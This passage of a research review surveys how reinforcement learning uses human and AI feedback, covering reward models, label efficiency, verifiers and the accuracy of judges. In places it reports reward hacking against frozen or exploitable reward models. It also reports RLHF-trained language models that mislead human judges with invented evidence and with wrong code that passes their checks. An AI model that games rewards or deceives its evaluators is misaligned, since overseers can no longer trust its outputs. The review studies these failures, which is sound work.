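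One way to reduce the human oversight needed is to make catastrophes common while someone is watching. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look Before You Leap* with a simulated sliding puck, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. During the oversight phase, they hid the penalty for collisions from the agent so that it would not learn to avoid them, and sometimes started it beside an obstacle. The overseer only had to mark the collisions themselves, which took about 0.1 seconds per observation. This phase lasted about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the four-legged robot, enough time at that rate to cover about 108,000 and 180,000 observations.

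The agent also learned to predict how its actions would affect its surroundings. Before each move, it simulated up to ten steps ahead, and if the copy of the overseer's judgement predicted a collision within those steps, a planning routine chose a different action. A Blocker that checked only the next action was enough for a puck that could stop at once. It failed for a puck that needed several steps to brake, but the version with look-ahead caused almost no collisions. Starting an agent next to an obstacle is harmless in a simulator, but with a real machine someone would have to intervene in time to prevent each collision.

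### Ten minutes of ratings, then a copy

With the Blocker, the game's score sets the agent's goal. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiment, the copy supplies part of the reward, so its errors can change what the agent tries to do. They recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm. Besides the treasure hunt, the participants trained agents to bowl and to chase an opponent through a maze. In each task, they rated the agent for ten minutes, then the copy took over for another ten.

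The methods differed little in Bowling. In the two maze tasks, agents trained with feedback had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than the same learning algorithm trained only on the environment's points, and they reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. Agents did better on average if their trainers had scored well on tests of abilities such as mentally rotating shapes, but the average over all 50 trainers was still well above the algorithm without feedback.

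These gains came from the whole twenty minutes of training, and the experiment cannot show how much the copy contributed. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the copy with a trainer who stayed for the second ten minutes. They judged how closely the copy matched the trainer by looking at its predictions for a few new episodes. The predictions seemed sensible, but they did not report an error rate. Ten minutes is also a short time for distribution shift to build up.

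The agent also received points from the environment along with the ratings. The paper does not state whether these points continued after the person left, but it describes the network as replacing only the person, which implies that they did. If so, an agent that was already finding the treasure kept receiving a correct signal however poor the network's ratings were. That would make the test much easier than one in which the network is the only source of reward.

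### The same step, praised or punished

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people rate actions by a fixed rule, which is the assumption behind fitting a copy of the trainer to their ratings. Online participants had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

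The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes it walked straight through the green (bad), took a detour around it (alright) or took the shortest permitted path (good). In the third episode every dog took the detour. The average rating for the first step of that episode was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People praised the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not.

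MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual in s. Suppose three routes lead from a junction in the maze, worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst route, V is about 1, so the middle route should be rated +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best route, V is about 3, and the middle route should be rated −1. The best route's rating falls from +2 to 0 as the agent comes to take it routinely.

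A copy that averages these ratings can rank the routes in the wrong order. Suppose the trainer rates the best route +2 ten times while it is new and 0 ninety times once it is normal, for an average of 0.2. The agent tries the middle route mostly in the early stages, and the trainer rates that route +1 twenty times and −1 twice, for an average of 0.82. A network fitted to all these ratings would score the middle route higher. If the trainer then left, further training would lead the agent away from the best route, even though the trainer had made no mistakes.

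The researchers' algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using each rating directly to make the last action more or less likely. A rating of 0 changes nothing, so trainers can stop praising what the agent already does well. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER, an earlier method that predicts a trainer's ratings, sometimes unlearned behaviour on the same robot. After many quick rewards for staying still, a single smaller one lowered the predicted rating, and the robot drove off. But COACH learns from a person's live reactions without building a copy of them, so it has no substitute for the trainer when the trainer leaves.

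### Comparing ratings only with their neighbours

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) checked whether the 50 maze trainers' rating standards changed over time. They used an image-recognition network to find moments that looked nearly identical but came at least 100 steps apart. Trainers often rated these moments very differently. The pattern was weaker in bowling, where the view changes little. Lapses of attention would produce a similar pattern, so this evidence alone does not prove that standards drifted.

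To address this, they assume that a trainer's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, and compare ratings only within that time. At two ratings per second, each five-second window contains ten ratings, which form 45 pairs. The method treats the higher-rated behaviour in each pair as preferred, but records no preference if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The window then moves forward by one rating. A ten-minute session yields about 10,800 different pairs this way, without taking any more of the trainer's time. A reward model then learns from the pairs under the Bradley-Terry rule.

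In the junction example, the best route scores one point higher than the middle one both early (+2 against +1) and late (0 against −1), so comparing them at either time ranks them correctly. In practice, the correction is only partial because an agent rarely tries two routes from the same junction within five seconds. Most pairs instead compare one situation with the next, and V may differ between them.

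A second version also combines trainers. Each of the 50 individual reward models scores both behaviours in every pair and gives its vote to the one with the higher score, or half a vote to each if the scores are close. The share of votes becomes the label. If behaviour A scores higher in 35 models, B scores higher in 10, and the scores are close in 5, A's label is 37.5/50, or 0.75. A final reward model is trained on these labels.

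Ji and Chen restarted training from the point where each trainer had left, so the methods differ only in the copy used afterwards. They also ran the second phase longer.

| Task | Ratings per trainer | Training after the trainer left | Comparisons from one trainer | Votes of all trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Better than the original copy, with the 15 trainers who scored highest on the cognitive tests | Better than the original copy |
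| Maze with treasure | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | Better with those 15 trainers, slightly worse with all 50 | Better than the original copy and a hand-written reward |
| Chase in a maze | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | Better with those 15 trainers | Better than the original copy and a hand-written reward |

Removing either the five-second window or the no-preference margin lowered performance. The effect of the window is better evidence for drifting standards than the similar-looking images are, because it shows that comparisons across longer periods make the reward model worse. Voting also beat the scripted reward that Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper bound on what human feedback could achieve.

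Voting takes much more human effort per task. Fifty trainers working ten minutes each spend more than eight hours in total, although many policies can share the resulting reward model. Training a single model on everyone's pooled ratings is simpler. It did better than voting in bowling but worse in the two maze tasks, where trainers gave conflicting ratings to similar behaviour.

In the maze tasks, the agents trained five times as long with the copy as they had with the person, which is a stronger test than the original ten minutes. That is still much shorter than in Road Runner, where the failure came only after 800 times the labelled experience. No human trainers stayed to the end of the experiment, so the remaining gap between the copy and the person is unknown.

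### Frozen and updated reward models

A reward model built from comparisons faces the same problem if people stop labelling. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used a full schedule of 500 labels before the main training and 6,300 spread over it, so the reward model was continually trained on new behaviour from the policy. The researchers also froze learned reward models and trained new policies on them. Persistent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without playing well, appeared only with the frozen models.

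However, updates did not always improve performance. Each policy began by imitating an expert's games. Adding preference labels then improved on imitation in eight of the nine games. In the ninth, Private Eye, it gave much worse results than imitation alone, unless the method also labelled clips of the expert as better than clips of the agent. The demonstrations typically halved the labelling time needed to reach a given level of performance.

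*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examined frozen rewards more closely, using labels from a script. The researchers first trained a policy and a reward model together on a simulated running robot. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch, scoring both policies by the true reward. Every run used the same number of comparisons, but the first policy trained for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the run.

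Longer training improved the first policy but made the new one worse. In the longest runs, most of the labelled clips showed the robot running well, so the reward model had little information about how a policy that still ran badly should improve. It could still guide a policy that was already good. The Pong overseer had a similar problem, because a competent agent produced too few examples of bad behaviour. The pattern did not appear in the researchers' simpler grid environments, so it may depend on the task.

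In one of those grids, an agent earns reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy seldom went outside, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes gave a square there a very high score by chance. Some new policies trained on that model did better than the original, but almost as many ended with a true reward near zero. Averaging five reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the labels, reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about the same with one model or five, so its performance did not reveal the problem.

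### Using the copy only for advice

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) gives the copy a more limited role. A trainer says how to improve an action, for example by turning further left, and a network learns to predict this advice. During training, the network corrects the agent's actions in every second episode, and the corrections stop after a set number of episodes. Because the reward always comes from the task itself, bad advice can waste time or lead the agent into a collision, but it cannot cause a bad outcome to be rewarded as a success.

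Most of the tests used a simulated trainer. In a billiards task, 500 to 1,000 pieces of advice reduced training steps by about a third. Getting the same speed-up by approving or disapproving of each action took five times as many labels. In a navigation task where the robot earned a positive reward only at its goal, ordinary reinforcement learning was ineffective, but adding 350 to 500 pieces of advice made it work. The researchers then gave 500 pieces of advice themselves in less than 40 minutes, trained a policy in simulation, and deployed it on a real four-legged robot, which got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

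The same kind of network can also correct a trained policy after something has changed. Errors can compound over repeated corrections, so Schiavi and colleagues used DAgger to collect new advice on the corrected actions. When they rotated a simulated robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, the robot's success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent. A network trained on 500 pieces of advice raised it to 82 per cent.

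The network did not help in a very different building, with narrow corridors and doorways. Without corrections, the robot reached its goal 68 per cent of the time and collided with something 4 per cent. When the network could change the robot's direction by up to 180 degrees, success fell to 61 per cent and collisions rose to 21 per cent. When the simulated trainer corrected the robot directly under the same limit, success was 93 per cent and collisions were 3 per cent.

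## How language models improve with more human feedback

Developers of language models have collected far more labels than the 700 to 5,500 per task that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and games. A viewer can tell within seconds whether a simulated robot is walking, but comparing two answers from a language model takes longer because someone has to read them, and they may be about anything from cooking to computer code.

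### From 65,000 comparisons to 1.4 million

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on one task, summarising Reddit posts. Labellers spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posters themselves 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A larger policy trained on the Reddit comparisons also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

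Each doubling of the labelled comparisons, from 8,000 up to 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over 3 points in total. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points without extra labelling.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on a much wider range of requests. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without labels. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The larger figure overstates the information in the rankings, because a ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but contains at most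 log₂(9!), or about 18.5, bits. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as the summarisation project. At Lambert's 2026 price of $1 or more per label, that would cost at least $1.4 million. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the labels arrived in weekly batches and that, to counter distribution shift, the developers gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training. Accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. These totals are the amounts developers chose to collect, and they may have needed less for the same result.

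### More prompts for the same reward model

Training the reward model requires labelled answers, while training the policy requires only prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) increased each kind of data separately.

With the reward model fixed, they trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily, but scores on most math and programming tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising. Across five tests, the policy's average score rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to between 52.0 and 53.9 after it, depending on the reward model and training method. Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one.

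This experiment added prompts rather than preference data, although later researchers have cited it as evidence that more preference data brings little improvement. The reward model improved when Hou and colleagues gave it more labelled data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, marked right or wrong, and tested how well the reward model picked a correct solution out of 64. Its performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, so 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each are a better use of 55,000 labels than 1,375 questions with 40. Meta's developers had followed the same principle when they asked labellers to compare only two answers per prompt so that they could cover more prompts.

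This is less certain for matters of taste. On a test of general conversation, policies trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with the 32-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in people's preferences.

### Which prompts the policy can learn from

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports that adding 5 million prompts to an original million brought no improvement. The policy's test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

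The reward model in this project compared each answer with a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers the model had written before reinforcement learning, as chosen by another reward model. A score of 0.5 meant the answer was as good as the reference. Answers to about 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. This happened more often at higher scores.

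The researchers then kept only the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest scores in each subject area, about half a million in total, and added them to the original million. Policies trained on the original prompts stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, while those trained with the selected prompts kept improving until about 4,000. Keeping 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10. In another test, the researchers also put programming and mathematics problems at the start of training. The larger of their two models then scored 67.6 in human evaluations, against 64.4 for the same model trained on the original prompts.

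The selection roughly doubled the number of useful training steps without any new human labels. The reward model stayed the same, so the gain probably came from removing prompts on which the policy could easily exploit it.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 choices

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, summarising and other tasks. For each prompt, the algorithm presented two answers and received one choice. The researchers compared four algorithms:

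| Algorithm | Answers compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | The reward model trains on all the choices, then the policy trains against it |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy, which changes every 25,600 choices | Both models retrain from their initial state on all choices so far |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | Both models change slightly after every 64 choices |
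| Information-directed | The two of those 16 on which estimates of the outcome differ most | As in the online algorithm |

Periodic training is close to what Meta did with its weekly batches. Shorter periods are known to work better, but every round requires training both models again, which adds up to a lot of compute. The online algorithm avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than the offline algorithm but much worse than the online one.

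The information-directed algorithm needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Its reward model therefore has 100 small additional parts, which all take the language model's internal representation of an answer as input. Each part has two networks that start with random weights, one that stays fixed and one that learns from the choices. It adds their outputs to produce its own estimate of the answer's score. The 100 estimates become similar for familiar kinds of answers, because the trained networks learn to compensate for the fixed ones, but the random differences remain for unfamiliar answers. The networks increase the size of the model by less than 5 per cent in total.

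Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, the algorithm calculates 100 probabilities that the first answer would win, then asks for a choice between the two answers in the pair whose probabilities vary most. If all 100 probabilities are 0.5, the variance is zero and a choice would teach the model very little. If half are 0.9 and half are 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and one choice will show which half is closer to the truth. A method that only looked for averages near 0.5 could not distinguish these two pairs.

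In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which leaves a labeller nothing to decide because both give the same answer. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

### A small constant that prevented collapse

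Earlier online algorithms improved for a number of batches and then got much worse. In their usual form, the policy update for an answer is proportional to

p − 1/2

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that this answer would be chosen over the other. If p is 0.7, training raises the probability of the better answer with a signal of 0.2 and lowers that of the worse one with a signal of −0.2. A developer can avoid the collapse by returning to an earlier version of the policy or by learning more slowly, but in the DeepMind experiments both remedies gave up some performance.

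Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant ε to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge:

p − 1/2 + ε

With ε = 0.05, for example, the two signals become 0.25 and −0.15. Training then reinforces good answers more strongly than it discourages bad ones, and the collapse did not occur.

This may be because the algorithm builds each candidate answer using only the five most probable tokens, or fragments of words, at each step. If it drew answers from the policy's full range of possible text, a constant added to every signal would cancel out on average. With only five tokens to choose from, the constant keeps shifting probability towards text that was already likely. This may counteract the negative signals, which take probability away from an answer without controlling where it goes.

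### What the tenfold saving measures

The information-directed algorithm performed as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline algorithm did with 200,000. Online learning with random pairs also did much better than offline learning, so the gain comes partly from using fresh answers and partly from picking informative ones. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported needing two to five times less feedback, on a narrower range of prompts.

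A reward model made all of these choices in place of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than Gemma, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored both answers, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to pick one at random. The same reward model was used to calculate the reported win rate, which is the average probability it gave to the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's answer on 1,000 new prompts.

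The experiment therefore measures how quickly each algorithm learns the preferences of one reward model. If that model overrates confident answers, a more efficient algorithm will learn to sound confident sooner, and its win rate will go up. Asghari and colleagues argue that the choices of such a large model are complex enough that the results are more likely to carry over to people. This reasonably addresses the concern that the simulated preferences were too simple, but the labels and the final score can still share the same errors. The simulator also follows exactly the choice rule that the learner assumes, which human labellers may not do, and B-Pref showed that mistaken answers can considerably harm learning.

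Using the algorithm with people would also require the labellers to be online while the model trained. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices mean about 313 updates, each of which has to wait for the labels from the previous one. If a vendor delivered labels weekly, the updates would take six years.

### How the thousandfold figure arises

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion with the offline one. They obtained this figure by fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n choices:

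w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The number a sets where the curve reaches 50 per cent, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If b is larger for the information-directed algorithm than for the other, the saving grows with n. If the saving grows from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230 times.

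A billion offline choices would be 5,000 times the largest number used in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100 per cent, which overoptimisation could prevent. The experiment measured the tenfold saving, but the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of two curves far outside the range of the data.

Both figures may be consistent with the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues, which applies to comparisons chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The offline algorithm chooses comparisons this way, but the information-directed algorithm does not, because earlier choices determine both which answers the policy writes and which two of them it submits for comparison.

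The logarithmic law helps to explain why the savings in human feedback look so large. Extra comparisons add so little that even a moderately better policy is equivalent to an enormous number of them. If one response in a hundred is relevant to each prompt, the formula implies that going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by only 18 per cent, and going from a million to a billion raises it by 30 per cent. An algorithm that got 18 per cent more improvement from the same 20,000 comparisons would therefore count as ten times as efficient.

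### Sending people the likely mistakes

Another way to save labels is to let an AI judge label everything and ask people only about the cases it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and the other of the Reddit summaries. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels every pair according to written criteria.
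2. A reward model trains on these labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label each one received.
3. At the bottom of the ranking are labels that the reward model strongly contradicts, and the method reverses these without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above them.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with the strongest agreement. Doubtful AI labels are left out, and the ranking starts again.

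A reward model can reveal mistakes in its own training data because it has to fit all the labels with one set of scores. If GPT-4o labels most pairs of a certain kind correctly and a few incorrectly, the incorrect labels will conflict with the pattern in the correct ones.

| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
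| Accuracy with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of a policy trained on AI labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

To calculate the win rates, another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each model's answers with those of a model that had only imitated good answers. People would have labelled about 9,700 of the 161,000 conversation pairs and 6,500 of the 93,000 summary pairs. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by only about 1 point for conversations and 2 for summaries.

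How the method used the labels mattered as much as which pairs it selected. In a test that used a weaker AI labeller on the conversations, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent. When the method neither repeated the human labels nor left out the doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8 per cent. With no human labels, it reached 75.7 per cent, so the reward model could not correct the AI labeller by itself.

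Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels in this experiment from existing datasets and altered many of them before starting. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the 25 per cent of conversation labels and 20 per cent of summary labels that contradicted its predictions. They did this because both datasets contain many labelling errors, and policies trained on the altered labels did achieve higher win rates. But the changes also made the labels more consistent, and so easier for another reward model to match. The experiment does not show that 6 per cent of the labels would reproduce the judgements people actually gave.

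The method also relies on the AI labeller's mistakes being inconsistent. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer summary, the reward model would learn that preference and strongly agree with the resulting wrong labels. Those labels would be at the top of the ranking, where people check less than 0.1 per cent of the data. A developer could instead train a separate model to select which pairs to send to people, but that model would need its own sample of human labels, including some on pairs where the AI labeller seemed reliable.

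### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Human labels vary in quality and price. Suppose a cheap labeller picks the better answer 70 per cent of the time and an expert does so 95 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the number of labels needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the labeller's accuracy. This factor is 6.25 for the cheap labeller and 1.23 for the expert, so about five cheap labels are worth one expert label. If a cheap label costs $1 and an expert label costs $10, cheap labels give the same precision for about half the money.

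Collecting more labels from cheap labellers does not correct systematic mistakes. If the labellers all miss a subtle error in a computer program and prefer the program because it is shorter, five thousand of them will agree on the wrong answer, and one expert label is more useful.

Meta's developers used both approaches. For demonstrations, they left out millions of examples from outside sources, got better results with fewer, more careful ones, and stopped at 27,540. For comparisons, they kept about 1.5 million from public datasets alongside their own 1.4 million, because the public ones did no visible harm. Poor demonstrations may do more harm because a policy copies them directly, while a poor comparison is only one of many influences on a reward model's scores.

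Stiennon and colleagues spent their own time improving the quality of the labels. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. A count of labels does not include this work, but it may have improved the result more than another 10,000 comparisons would have.

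### When a program can check the answer

A program called a verifier can check some answers, either by comparing the final number in a solution with the correct one or by running code against a set of tests. In the ByteDance experiments, scores on tasks with verifiers rose throughout training. On tasks where a reward model compared answers with a known correct one, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where the reward model had only an earlier model's best answer for comparison, scores began to fall after about step 2,100. Because the tasks differed, these results do not cleanly compare the three kinds of reward, but the order is what one would expect if verifiers are harder to exploit.

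With verifiers, people spend their time writing tasks, correct answers and tests instead of comparing answers. A test applies to every answer the policy will ever give to that task, while a comparison label applies only to two particular answers and becomes less useful as the policy moves away from them. If writing a set of tests takes an hour and comparing two long answers takes two minutes, the tests save time once they replace more than 30 comparisons.

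Hou and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and calculated each answer's reward by subtracting the average score from its own score and dividing by the spread of the scores. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their scores are the same and the policy can't learn from comparing them. As the policy improves during training, it gets every answer right on more tasks, so someone has to keep supplying harder ones. Shen and colleagues concluded from their own results that good prompts are scarce, and suggested having language models write them.

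Automatic checks can also replace some detailed human marking. Hou and colleagues scored each step of a mathematical solution by having a model complete the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reached the right answer. A reward model trained on these scores was better than an ordinary reward model at picking correct mathematical solutions. On science questions and programming, where it had no step scores to learn from, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

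For tasks with no single right answer, people can write a rubric, a list of criteria for an AI judge to apply. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple rubric for judging summaries, which listed six qualities, such as accuracy and conciseness, roughly in order of importance. Such a list takes little time to write, but the accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone was 78.8 per cent, so the judge still needed checking.

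A score that a program can calculate may also measure the wrong thing. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from models trained only by imitation. For summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Selecting summaries by ROUGE score stopped improving their quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than selecting them with a reward model.

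Even good tests cover only part of what people want from an answer. The ByteDance model that trained early on programming problems did better on coding tests. Human evaluators found its answers more accurate and richer in content, but also found that its code more often failed to display properly.

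## How accurate the judges are, human and simulated

To measure how accurate a judge is, researchers need a more reliable standard to compare it with. For a computer program, this may be a full set of tests, and for a question about a story, it may be the judgments of several readers with no time limit. Without such a standard, researchers can only measure how often judges agree with one another, even though judges who agree may all be wrong.

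### People on easy and hard judgements

People made few mistakes when judging short clips of Atari games. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people two harder tasks and set time limits they considered decent.

| Judgement | Time | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two Atari clips is better | A few seconds | 5–10% |
| Whether a program solves an algorithmic problem | Up to 10 minutes | 31% |
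| Whether an answer about a long story is right | Up to 3 minutes | 41–43% |

The readers in the last row did only slightly better than chance, which is 50 per cent. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The readers had three minutes, so they could only search for relevant passages. The three rows involve different people and time limits, so they do not show how fast errors increase with difficulty.

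### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The last two rows describe models that had only learned to imitate good answers. Wen and colleagues then trained these models with reinforcement learning and had people judge the new outputs under the same limits, without telling them which model had produced each one. For each story question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers judged the result. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and could run them on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

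| Reward used in training | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: model of human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories: model of general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. On the story questions, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

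Wen and colleagues used a simulated judge to reward programs. They had noticed that people usually ran two or three simple tests, so the judge approved any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. The full tests, which define correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts. The simulated judge therefore closely matched programmers who check code in a hurry, and the policy learned to write programs that such programmers approve.

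Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not determine whether its answers were correct.

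Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the one with general chat preferences. They used a newer language model, supplied the full story and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. Without the story text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the tests with people. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model saw no story because human judges in earlier work had not had the whole story either.

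The measurements of human error still hold despite this criticism, because people did approve many more wrong outputs after training. It is less clear how often ordinary training produces such outputs. The faulty set-up resembles a task in which neither the policy nor its judge can find the truth, where training may only be able to make the policy more persuasive.

A judge's error rate can also change during training. At the start, people would approve about 30 of every 100 wrong programs they were shown. By the end, people with the same skills and time would approve about 48.

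### Experts with different standards

More time does not remove disagreement if people want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised with the scale together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

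The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or measurement error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and those for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

The lowest value was for how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

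Adding raters would make the average score more stable but would not settle this question. For all qualities together, reliability is 0.269 for one rater and 0.525 for the average of three, and the standard formula implies that nine raters would raise it above 0.75. But if one psychiatrist gives a 2 and another gives a 4, a reward model trained on the average would learn to give a 3, which neither of them proposed.

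People disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could be most dangerous. Scores for these responses deviated by about 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit disorder. The scores came from only three people, whom the researchers had chosen for their different approaches. The correlations may also be low partly because small disagreements account for most of the variation in scores when nearly all responses are about equally good.

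### Early results with AI labels

The first large experiments with AI judges used them for only some of the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 135,000 human comparisons of how helpful answers were. A language model supplied about 183,000 comparisons of how harmless they were, each time applying one of 16 written principles. On a test of 438 comparisons, the largest models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on human labels if they reasoned step by step before choosing. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than earlier ones trained on human labels about harm.

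Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). The AI judge's labels matched human labels on about 78 per cent of pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained one policy on each kind of label and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with the starting model's. People preferred the new summaries 71 per cent of the time with AI labels and 73 per cent with human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. In a test of harmlessness, people rated 88 per cent of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76 per cent after training on human labels and 64 per cent for the starting model.

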